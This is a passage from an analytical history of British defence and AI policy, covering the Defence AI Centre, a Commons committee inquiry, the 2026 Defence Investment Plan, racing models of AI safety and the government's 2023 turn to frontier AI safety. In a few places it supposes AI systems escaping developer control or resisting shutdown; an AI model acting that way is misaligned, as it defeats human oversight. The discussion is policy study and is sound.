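By March 2024 the centre was monitoring more than 250 research and development projects, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament. A year later Lord Coaker, a defence minister, told peers that the ministry had over 400 AI-related projects and programmes (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025)). In 2022 the ministry had reported more than 200 research programmes. The three counts cover different things, so they do not prove that activity doubled, and they do not measure how much AI the armed forces use.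 When asked what share of military capabilities include AI, the ministry said it could not give accurate figures because its definition covers techniques that have been widely used for decades.

Figures for the centre's staff and budget are hard to find, but its standing inside the ministry is clearer. It is led by a one-star officer (a brigadier or equivalent), three ranks below the heads of the army, navy and air force. Outside witnesses questioned by MPs were unsure where the centre was based or whether it had a physical presence. It was also unclear to techUK whether the centre had the power to impose an approach on the services, which have their own AI centres.

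This weakness also matters for safety, because the centre helps write the standards for testing AI. If the navy wanted to field a program that fell short of those standards, a brigadier would be poorly placed to stop an admiral. The 2024 rulebook eased the problem by sending the riskiest projects to more senior officials.

In July 2022 Dstl and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, launched a separate research body, the AI Research Centre for Defence. The ministry's chief scientific adviser funds it. In *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022), Dstl did not state a budget but expected at least five to eight new academic posts from September 2022, with room to grow.

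Dstl named six example topics for the research centre:

- training machines with very little data
- applying AI to war games
- the limits of AI models
- managing many sensors at once
- AI designed around its users
- ethics.

The third topic bears most directly on safety. Researchers who can work out in advance where a model will fail could, for instance, tell a commander not to trust an image classifier in fog. The second topic, using AI to play war games better, differs from the scenario studies that the ministry had promised because it does not require anyone to play a game about AI going wrong. Dstl described the centre's purpose as solving the problems that hold back "advances in AI capability", so the safety topics were part of a programme for making AI more useful. They still matter, because a commander cannot make much use of a model that fails without warning.

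### The Defence Committee's inquiry

The fullest public account of how far the ministry met its commitments is the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). A sub-committee started the inquiry in December 2023, received 22 written submissions and questioned academics, companies and ministers. The general election of July 2024 stopped it from reporting, so the new committee took over the evidence and published its conclusions on 10 January 2025. Payne advised both committees.

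Officials had given the sub-committee a fairly positive account in March 2024. The House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) records Paul Lincoln, then the ministry's second most senior civil servant, saying that it had made "substantial progress" on the strategy's actions. When an MP asked who was in charge, Cartlidge named the defence secretary, with Lincoln responsible from day to day. Lincoln then described a policy unit, several boards, a set of delivery organisations and a chief information officer. But on whether defence had the resources and skills to keep up, Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy head of Strategic Command, said "the easy answer is no" and that the whole country was short of them.

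The committee sided with the sceptics, finding a "say-do gap" between the ministry's statements about AI and its behaviour. It thought officials still treated AI as "a novelty or a niche interest". Two and a half years after the strategy came out, the committee could not tell which parts of defence had sent in the responses due within six months. Only the army had published a full AI strategy. The navy had written a plan, and the ministry had an implementation plan for the whole strategy, but neither was public. Several witnesses said that few AI projects got beyond small experiments.

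The MPs had trouble measuring the ministry's effort. They heard one estimate, from the engineering firms KBR and Frazer-Nash rather than the government, that the British military AI sector was worth about £285 million in 2023 and would reach £1.2 billion by 2028. Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, said that Britain put considerably more money into AI than other European countries, though this comparison does not show whether Britain met its own plans.

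Some of the evidence concerned language models, which the strategy had overlooked. Faculty, a British AI company, wrote that rapid progress in these models had already made some of the strategy's key assumptions obsolete. Palantir, an American software company, said that armed forces and businesses elsewhere were already using several techniques that the ministry had classed as "AI Next". Both firms sell AI and, like many of the other witnesses, would gain if the ministry bought it faster. Their complaints are still credible, because independent academics made similar ones and Cartlidge admitted that the ministry was not yet "at the highest level of AI preparedness".

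Among the witnesses, some companies wanted a refresh, but Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, thought AI was moving so fast that any new version would be out of date on arrival. The committee recommended a strategy that the ministry could adjust continually. This may work for a list of useful technologies, but it is less suited to managing risk. Without a scheduled review to prompt them, officials may never reconsider a danger that looked remote two years earlier.

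The committee's recommendations mostly concerned speed and leadership. It wanted the chief of the defence staff, the head of the armed forces, to lead the change and the Defence AI Centre to have its own building. It told the ministry to become more comfortable with risk, rapid change and cheap equipment that forces can improve as they use it. It also asked for a progress report on every objective in the strategy.

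That last request covered the fourth objective, which includes the promises on escalation and existential risk, but the MPs did not pursue those promises themselves. The earlier sub-committee had decided not to collect evidence on whether military AI was safe, reliable and accountable, because the House of Lords had just studied those questions. But the Lords inquiry was about weapons, so it largely left out what Britain would do if a civilian AI system escaped its developer's control. The Commons inquiry did not cover this either. Several suppliers had a commercial reason to complain about a missing cloud service, but none had a commercial reason to complain that this study was missing.

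On 4 April 2025 the government published its reply to the House of Commons Defence Committee, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). The committee had wanted the main action plan to come with the government's response to a new defence review, and that review was still two months away.

### What secrecy can and cannot hide

The lack of published scenario studies is weak evidence that the ministry did none. A useful study would expose British weaknesses, such as which power stations or data centres officials could not shut down quickly, so nobody would expect the ministry to publish it. The same applies to a study of how AI might help an enemy blind the satellites that warn of a missile launch.

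Governments usually hide the content of sensitive work more carefully than its existence. The nuclear weapons programme is among the ministry's most secret work, yet it has a named head, a separate budget and a line in public accounts. The ministry has created public posts for people who approve AI projects, teach AI skills and buy AI systems, but it has not announced one for extreme AI risks, which suggests that no such post exists. A few officials may be working on the subject without a title, but their managers could then easily move them to other work.

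The promise also depended on organisations outside the ministry. In February 2023, less than eight months after the strategy came out, the government merged one of them, the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, into a new science department. The work could have continued there, and the AI Safety Institute later became an obvious partner for it.

The evidence is better for confidence-building, which has to be visible to work. In November 2023 Britain joined other states in backing an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Those states accept that armed forces should be able to detect unintended behaviour in a system and switch it off. This is a real but non-binding commitment about accidents. Russia and China have not joined, so it does little to address the ministry's worry in 2022 that two hostile forces could misread each other's machines. Diplomats may have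 raised the subject privately, but private talks would not help a frigate captain who did not know about them.

### The reviews of June 2025

Keir Starmer's Labour government ordered a Strategic Defence Review within weeks of taking office in July 2024. The review's terms of reference referred to "Digital Age technologies" but did not name AI. Lord Robertson, who had complained in 2021 that the Integrated Review lacked a prioritised plan, led the review with two other outside experts.

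AI had become much more prominent by the time the review came out on 2 June 2025. The House of Lords Library describes an "integrated force" in which the army, navy and air force would combine crewed and uncrewed equipment and use more AI. A few days earlier, the defence secretary, John Healey, had announced over £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web. According to UKPOL's *UK to Deploy ‘Digital Targeting Web’ and Launch New Cyber Command*, the web would connect sensors and weapons across all the services so that, for example, a fighter jet or drone could destroy a target found by a ship's radar.

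The targeting web could save lives by cutting the time between seeing a missile launcher and hitting it. It also creates new ways for mistakes to spread. Suppose software on a frigate labels a trawler as a missile boat. A second program, which ranks targets, receives the label without the radar data and puts the trawler near the top of its list. The pilot of an F-35 then sees a recommendation that two systems seem to support, although only one of them has examined the trawler. The ministry had warned in 2022 about unexpected results when several systems interact, and the targeting web makes such interactions routine. Its designers could reduce the danger by having the first program send the original data and its level of confidence along with the label.

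The National Security Strategy followed on 24 June 2025. One of its three pillars was to increase Britain's "sovereign and asymmetric capabilities", meaning industries and technologies, including AI, that the country controls or in which it has a particular edge. This resembles the 2021 idea of strategic advantage, but with more emphasis on not depending on other countries.

### The Defence Investment Plan of June 2026

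The 2025 review left the spending decisions to a later plan. techUK (2026) noted that it was originally due in autumn 2025, and it finally appeared on 30 June 2026. In *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the Ministry of Defence set out £298 billion of spending over four years. The sums most closely connected with AI are these:

| Item | Amount over four years |
|---|---|
| Drones and other autonomous systems | Over £5 billion |
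| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion |
| UK Defence Innovation, which develops new technology | £1.6 billion |
| Taskforce RAID and Project FRONTIER, for AI | £200 million |

The last row is less than a tenth of 1% of the total, but it greatly understates the spending on AI, because the targeting web, the army's ASGARD targeting project and the autonomous fighters planned to fly beside crewed ones also depend on AI. Adding up the rows would not give the total for AI either, because much of the money for drones will go on airframes and engines. The plan improves on the 2021 annex, which gave no separate figure for AI, but it does not give the total cost of military AI.

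The targeting web had made some progress by March 2026. That month, the officer directing the Integrated Warfare Centre told Janes that the Commando Force had tested a first version in Norway and that an "incremental uplift" would follow by the end of the year. The centre's name resembles that of the joint warfare centre promised in 2022, which was supposed to protect British AI from attack and work out how to counter an enemy's AI. It is not clear that the Integrated Warfare Centre does either.

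Dan Jarvis, who signed the 2026 plan as defence secretary, had told an MP in February about the science department's register of loss-of-control scenarios. His foreword, the executive summary and the list of investment priorities do not mention loss of control or existential risk from AI. They present AI as something the armed forces need more of. Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, a summary for people who follow Parliament, reports that the government also aims to strengthen governance of the forces' use of AI.

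The government did announce money for AI risk on the same day, but outside the plan. The Prime Minister's Office's *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (2026) announced £115 million "on top of this" to defend Britain against threats from AI. The money would fund work that included using AI to improve biosecurity and trying to "mitigate risks posed by autonomous AI agents". That wording could cover both a criminal's hacking program and an agent that nobody controls, but it attributes risk to the agents themselves. The Ministry of Defence had avoided doing so in 2022, when it wrote that AI was "not itself a threat".

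The same announcement included £100 million for the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which the plan calls RAID, to get AI to the armed forces faster. The £115 million for defence against AI was slightly more than this, but far less than the funding for the targeting web or the drones. The government did not say how it would divide the £115 million between biosecurity, AI agents and other threats, or which department would spend it.

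The yearly check on the 2022 strategy was internal, but the ministry must report to Parliament on the new investment plan every year, starting by July 2027. Starmer's government has since left office, so a later government will write the first report. MPs will be able to use it to ask what RAID did with its £100 million, but the plan's summary lists no comparable sum for studies of extreme risk.

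## Whether competition with rivals crowds out attention to AI risk

By 2026 the Ministry of Defence had delivered more on its promises about capability than on its promises about extreme risk. Fear of falling behind rivals may explain this, but so may bureaucratic habit, since opening an office is easier than studying a danger nobody has seen. Scholars disagree about how competition makes technology less safe and whether it always does, and they were already arguing about this when the British strategies appeared.

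### What happens when AI becomes a security matter

Political scientists use "securitisation" for the process by which an issue becomes a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a leader or institution presents something as a threat to survival. If the audience accepts this, the issue leaves ordinary politics and exceptional measures become legitimate, whether or not the threat is real. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes a passage in which they compare securitisation to placing a bet or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act.

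Applying the theory also means identifying whose survival is at stake, and for AI the answer changes the policy. If Britain's position among states needs protecting, the threat is a rival with better AI, and the obvious response is to build more AI. A British system could itself be the threat if humanity needs protecting. The Defence AI Strategy contains both ideas but has only a few lines on protecting humanity.

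Security issues tend to attract resources out of proportion to the harm they cause. De Wilde and Andrej Zwitter compared about 150,000 road deaths a year in 56 countries with an average of 5,312 terrorism deaths a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004. Governments treat terrorism as a top security priority and leave road safety to ordinary regulation. People worried about a neglected danger therefore have a reason to want it labelled a security issue.

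The label also narrows the discussion. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, points out that security establishments can classify information and decide who takes part in a programme, which gives them unusual influence over how everyone else understands it. Simon Beard's complaint that Britain's secret risk assessment did not get proper peer review is a small example. If the people with clearance worry mainly about China, they may never hear from anyone who thinks their own system is dangerous.

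Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes another hazard, the "security dilemma". One state takes a defensive step, other states cannot tell that it is defensive and take their own precautions, and all of them end up less secure.

Securitisation theory only partly fits British AI policy. Its classic cases involve emergency powers, whereas the British government published its AI strategies, consulted outsiders and suspended no laws. Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, have studied how security also works through routines such as paperwork and surveillance, which is closer to what happened in Britain. The theory also predicts that AI as a whole will get more attention, but not whether officials will focus on enemies or on accidents.

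### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument about incentives mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

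A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from *e* = 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to *e* = 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams compete, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start at a safety level of 0.9. Each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If either team cuts its safety to 0.8 while the other stays at 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.8 = 0.476, so both teams have a reason to cut.

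The teams stop cutting safety when both reach 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. Each can then expect 0.25, and a team that cut further to 0.4 could expect only 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.238. Both would have been better off at complete safety, with 0.5 each, but either could have gained from there by cutting safety while the other did not.

The general formula balances the gain from cutting safety against the loss. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, because the team wins one time in *n* and then runs the extra risk. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). If this value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

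Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With µ still at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
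| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Every case in the table becomes safer with less enmity and more dangerous with more teams. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble and a leader that can see a close runner-up will skimp on precautions. On this model, the "net assessment" of rivals that Policy Exchange admired in the Integrated Review could make a race riskier. Armstrong and colleagues added that secrecy has a drawback too, because it can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

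The results depend on the strong assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, the first to finish takes everything, and each team chooses only once. They also require capability to matter little compared with risk-taking. If µ were 2 instead of 1, the two hostile teams in the worked example would choose complete safety. At *e* = 1, a team considers disaster no worse than defeat, so a government that thought human extinction worse than a Chinese lead in AI would behave more cautiously than such a team.

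The kind of military adoption Britain planned in 2022 fits these assumptions poorly. Armed forces introduce hundreds of systems over many years, so a rival that gets a planning tool first has not won the contest, especially if the tool then fails.

The model is closer to a race for AI that could dominate everyone else. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies similar reasoning to Washington and Beijing. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other side will succeed.

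The teams in the model fully understand the danger and cut safety because they gain by it, so better information about the risk would not change their behaviour. The racing argument therefore differs from the claim that competition distracts officials. A ministry could describe existential risk accurately and still rush a dangerous system into service, and one whose strategy never mentions the subject might have no reason to neglect safety.

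### When the race is mostly talk

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, argued that the language of racing can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. They worried it would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and make conflict between states more likely. A government that keeps hearing it is in a race may start to act as though it is, and others will respond. Three years later, the British government made "strategic advantage", a phrase from the paper's title, the first objective of the Integrated Review.

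Chatham House (2023) noted that a state in a hurry might keep ethical rules and use them to get ahead, rather than ignore them. The government's hope in the Integrated Review that ethical frameworks would encourage "early adoption" fits this pattern. Such rules can still protect people, but they are likely to be weakest where safety and speed conflict.

ÓhÉigeartaigh has since gone further, arguing that the story of an American–Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He holds that Western companies and investors promote this story and often benefit from it, and that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites his similar conclusion that "US-associated actors" constructed almost all of the narrative.

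Some of the evidence is in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is based on a forthcoming paper that ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading applications through industry and does not mention AGI. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Meanwhile, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on President Trump's AI plan and tied every request to the rivalry, including one for looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Amazon telling the same consultation that open markets would best serve national security.

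This evidence is stronger for the claim that companies exploit the race than for the claim that China is not in it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Transformer reports that China promises in its latest five-year plan to explore ways of developing it. If the race is between companies rather than countries, the pressure to skimp on safety could be just as strong, and it would continue even if governments stopped talking about China.

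Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of existential risk itself draws attention and regulation away from people whom automated systems already harm. This complaint and the concern that competition with rivals crowds out AI risk could both be right, since officials have limited time and a ministry can neglect several dangers at once.

### What security officials can contribute

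Defenders of a security framing can point out that security work routinely includes preparing for rare disasters. Military planners have spent decades preparing for a nuclear war that has not happened, with larger budgets than a civil AI office could expect. They can also handle material that should not be published, such as details of how a model might help someone make a pathogen. Companies may tell a secure agency about a weakness that they would never describe in public.

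Some people who work on security appear interested in extreme AI risk. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a September 2025 forum in the United States Capitol on what AGI could mean for national security and global risk, including which warning signs to watch for. The federation organised the forum with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so the event is better evidence that such groups can get a hearing than of what defence officials think.

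Not everyone agrees that slower is safer. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments cannot tell how close their rivals are. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, getting through it quickly has some appeal. The racing model gives a reason to doubt this, because uncertainty about capabilities restrains the teams in that model.

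States have also cooperated on safety with bitter rivals. In the 1970s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, by the American commission NSCAI, gives this example when it suggests that Washington might share some AI safeguards with Russia and China.

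The commission was unsure, however, whether AI had any equivalent of a lock on a warhead, which makes the weapon safer without making it more destructive. A method that stops an image classifier from mistaking a tractor for a tank in snow makes the classifier both safer and a better weapon, so a government would be reluctant to give it to an enemy. A method for confirming that an AI system has really shut down might be easier to share, because it adds little to what the system can do in battle.

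### The American commission and NATO

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created through a 2018 defence bill, published its final report about two weeks before the Integrated Review. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. It framed AI as a competition more bluntly than the British did. The Washington Times (2021) quoted its statement that "we must win the AI competition", with China as the rival. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted that the commissioners called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment".

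Yet the commission wrote much more about danger than the British government did that month. It acknowledged the potential danger of AGI and called for research on value alignment. In the chapter on weapons, NSCAI warned that competition could push states to field "new and untested systems" and leave people less time to oversee them. It recommended talks with Russia and China, and a public statement that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also proposed "automated escalation tripwires", limits built into military systems to prevent certain kinds of escalation without a human decision.

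Even so, the commissioners saw the problem as mostly foreign. They judged that existing American procedures could ensure safe and reliable weapons, but that Russia had shown it was willing to deploy under-tested ones. They were less confident about their own side in NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, where they wrote that traditional testing was not good enough for AI and that only the defence department had a dedicated lead for responsible AI. Other national security agencies mostly relied on part-time volunteers. Their first reason for fixing this was that leaders would not adopt systems that routinely failed. The British ministry later took a similar view, treating testing as a condition of rapid adoption.

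NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in October 2021, set out six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability comes closest to addressing loss of control, because it covers the ability to notice unintended behaviour and switch a system off, but like the British rulebook of 2024, it assumes that switching the system off will work.

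NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that generative AI became a top priority, though NATO at first released only a summary with few details. Army Technology's *Nato unveils new AI strategy amid rising security concerns* (2024) reported that NATO had recognised AI-enabled disinformation as a concern for the first time. Disinformation is misuse of AI by people, and the revision still aimed to speed up adoption. NATO also has no power to regulate AI companies, so one would not expect it to lead on the risks of their models.

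### Similar framing, different policy

The American example suggests that a focus on competition does not reliably crowd out attention to extreme AI risk. According to Transformer, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to beating China. But in October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Britain also turned to frontier AI safety that year.

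By then, American officials had combined the two concerns. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because of worries about AGI. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and sat on the commission, among those behind the policy. To people who expected AGI to give its first owner lasting dominance, slowing China looked like a safety measure. A critic could fairly reply that the restrictions also increased the enmity described in the racing model.

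The European Union also made rules for the most capable models, but mainly to protect consumers and rights. That makes it harder to attribute the American and British policies to the security framing. ChatGPT's release is an obvious common cause of all three.

Shared vocabulary is a poor guide to policy. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, published from 2023 to 2025. They measured which words often appeared within 15 words of one another. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, the equivalent term, which also means security, was most closely associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang concluded that the three were governing different things under the same name. They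 did not study Britain, and because many of their texts were laws and orders, the results cannot show that a way of talking about AI caused a policy.

American policy after 2023 is better evidence of what race language can do. MeriTalk reported that in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation. Two months later *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded after his commission closed, urged "moonshot" programmes to beat China. Both groups took AGI seriously and concluded that America should build it faster, so belief in very powerful AI does not by itself make officials cautious.

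President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the order had held American companies back without regard to whether China would hold back its own. This is stronger evidence of crowding out than the number of times a strategy mentions China, because Sacks named a specific safety measure and gave China as a reason for dropping it. The British government reasoned similarly in 2024 when it refused to define autonomous weapons, although that dispute was about a possible treaty and had little to do with loss of control.

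## How the government came to frontier AI safety in 2023

The British government changed direction on AI during 2023. In March it announced a taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability. By September the taskforce had a new name and the job of finding out how dangerous the most advanced models were, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The order of events between March and November is the best available evidence of what caused the change.

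### The steps, in order

Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

| Date in 2023 | What happened | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Sunak creates the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | A competitive edge in science |
| 13 March | The Integrated Review Refresh announces a taskforce on foundation models | British capability |
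| 29 March | DSIT publishes a white paper on AI regulation | Innovation |
| April | The Foundation Model Taskforce gets £100 million | Adoption of safe AI |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Benefits and risks, including existential ones |
| June | Sunak announces a summit, and Ian Hogarth becomes the taskforce's chair | Safety research, alongside opportunities |
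| 7 September | The body becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce | Evaluation of risk |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park, and the AI Safety Institute opens | Misuse and loss of control |

The taskforce first appears in the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, an update to the 2021 review. Ministers wanted the taskforce to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models" and to advise them directly. They expected these models to have far-reaching effects on security as well as prosperity, but the passages on the taskforce do not mention safety. The day after the update was published, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT.

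The 29 March white paper largely kept to the July 2022 plan, which left AI to existing regulators. It mentioned existential risk from AGI only in passing, as an unlikely but high-impact danger. Four months after ChatGPT's release, therefore, both the security and civil sides of government still saw language models mainly as an opportunity.

The taskforce's purpose then shifted in stages. Its £100 million in funding dates from April, according to Computer Weekly. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament that September said the money was meant to help Britain adopt "the next generation of safe AI". In June, when Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair, the UK government promised in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research" while also seizing the opportunities. In September, ministers said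 the taskforce's new name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could threaten "public safety and global security".

Computer Weekly wrote that the government had created the taskforce to carry out safety research. That description fits the June announcement much better than the March one. Most of the change happened in the three months between them, so a good explanation has to account for that timing.

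### The Refresh beside the 2021 review

Officials wrote the Refresh after ChatGPT's release but before most of the public warnings of 2023, so it gives a fair idea of what they had taken from the earlier strategies. The table compares its statements about AI with those the UK Government made in March 2021.

| Subject | March 2021 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's position | "an early lead" | "a top five nation" |
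| Kind of AI | AI in general, with no system named | Foundation models, with ChatGPT and Google's Bard named |
| Aim | To stay "ahead of growing international competition" | To be "at the forefront of this technology" |
| Means | The Office for AI, fellowships, a partnership of nearly £1 billion | A taskforce reporting to the prime minister |
| Choice of technologies | Own-collaborate-access, with AI, quantum computing and engineering biology as examples | The same framework, with semiconductors and telecoms added |
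| Ethics | "effective and ethical adoption" | Not mentioned in the passage on AI |
| Harm from AI | None linked to AI by name | People can do harm remotely and sometimes anonymously |
| Threats to humanity | Climate change and loss of species | Climate change and loss of species |

The row on harm shows an improvement, because in 2023 the UK government connected harm to AI. It used AI as its example of technology that had become more capable and more widely available, giving people an "increased ability to threaten, harm and damage countries, societies and individuals". The harm it described was still misuse by adversaries.

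Otherwise the Refresh follows the thinking of 2021 and in places hardens it. It now describes systemic competition as "the dominant geopolitical trend". The chapter on resilience again leaves out AI, though it discusses disinformation, cyber attacks and the release of dangerous organisms from laboratories. The Refresh says Britain will try to reduce the risk of great powers going to war through miscalculation, but the passages on this do not mention the Ministry of Defence's warning nine months earlier that AI might make such mistakes more likely.

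The drafters also listed the National AI Strategy among the documents that supported the 2021 review, so they already had agreed government wording on AGI and catastrophic risk. They also had a new technology that made both subjects more pressing, and a reason to write about it, but they used none of that wording. This is strong evidence against the idea that the strategies had made officials comfortable with the subject, at least those who wrote security policy.

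The 2021 review's approach helps to explain the omission. The government later described the review as "moving away from a predominantly risk-management approach to national security", a shift Policy Exchange had praised. When strategy starts from rivals, the obvious response to ChatGPT is that Britain should have something similar.

### What the strategies contributed

The 2021 review did lead to new institutions. It promised new teams to look ahead at science and technology and decide where Britain should try to lead. The Foundation for Science and Technology's reading list *Strategic Advantage* dates the launch of the National Science and Technology Council to June 2021. The Office for Science and Technology Strategy supported the council. When Sunak created DSIT, he moved that office into the new department, along with the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers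 on scientific evidence.

He also gave DSIT's secretary of state a permanent seat on the National Security Council, the country's main security committee. Hogarth reported to that minister and to Sunak. If the taskforce's researchers found that a model could help someone design a pathogen, the minister could take the news to the council. The 2021 review had argued that science belonged at the centre of security policy, and the taskforce benefited from that argument even though it had been made with national advantage in mind.

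GO-Science, home of the horizon-scanning team promised in March 2022, is the most direct link to the earlier commitments. Between April and September 2023 it studied the risks of frontier AI with over 50 outside experts for a discussion paper, which the government published just before the summit. The paper used the official definition of frontier AI, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under this definition, a model can stop being frontier AI as the most advanced models improve.

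If the horizon-scanning team did this work, the earlier promise eventually proved useful. But the work started about five months after ChatGPT's release, and much of the knowledge came from outside. A team that had been studying AI safety since 2022 would presumably have had something to contribute to the Refresh.

Three of the seven initial members of the new taskforce's advisory board came from national security (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023): the director of GCHQ, the chief scientific adviser for national security, and the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and one was a family doctor. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. The other, Jonathan Black, was a former deputy national security adviser.

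This list is weak evidence of the Integrated Review's influence. Britain would have had a director of GCHQ without the review, and the taskforce said it involved her because some risks from frontier models concern national security. None of the seven held a post in the Ministry of Defence, although that ministry had written more about military AI risk than any other part of government. Clifford chaired the agency for high-risk research promised in the 2021 review, but he was also a well-known investor in technology start-ups and might have got the job anyway.

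The working staff had even less to do with the strategies. The director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office and had previously worked on COVID-19 and Brexit. The researchers had experience at companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft and at American AI safety research organisations. The taskforce's first list of partners included none of the four bodies that the Ministry of Defence had named in 2022 as experts on AI ethics and safety. However, Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI later in 2023, had helped set up one of them, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

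A fairly small community of researchers advised officials on the strategies and then supplied people for the government's work on frontier AI safety in 2023. This links the two periods, but the strategies need not have caused the later work, since the same researchers would still have been available if ministers had ignored them in 2021.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments separated intentional misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The National AI Strategy had distinguished hostile users from unsafe technology in much the same way. The distinction in both documents probably came from the research literature, where it was standard. Direct copying is less likely because of the long silence on the subject between the two documents.

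In his own account of the taskforce's origins, published in September 2023, Hogarth thanked Sunak for releasing Ilott. He also praised Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, for recruiting a doctoral student in April who had "materially influenced" the government's investment in safety. He did not mention the Integrated Review or either AI strategy. As a new chair he had reason to flatter his sponsors, but he also had reason to mention earlier work if he had inherited any. Officials cited other historical models. The government based the taskforce on its Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, and Hogarth praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy, a reference to the officer who ran the American project to build the atomic bomb.

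### Causes outside the strategies

ChatGPT is the best-supported explanation for why the government created the taskforce. The government gave this explanation itself when it announced the taskforce, in the same paragraph in which it discussed the launch of ChatGPT and Bard. But ChatGPT does not explain why the government turned to safety, since ministers first responded to it with a plan for British AI capability.

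The public warnings fit the timing better. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, announced he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak had met the three executives six days earlier, and his office's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed.

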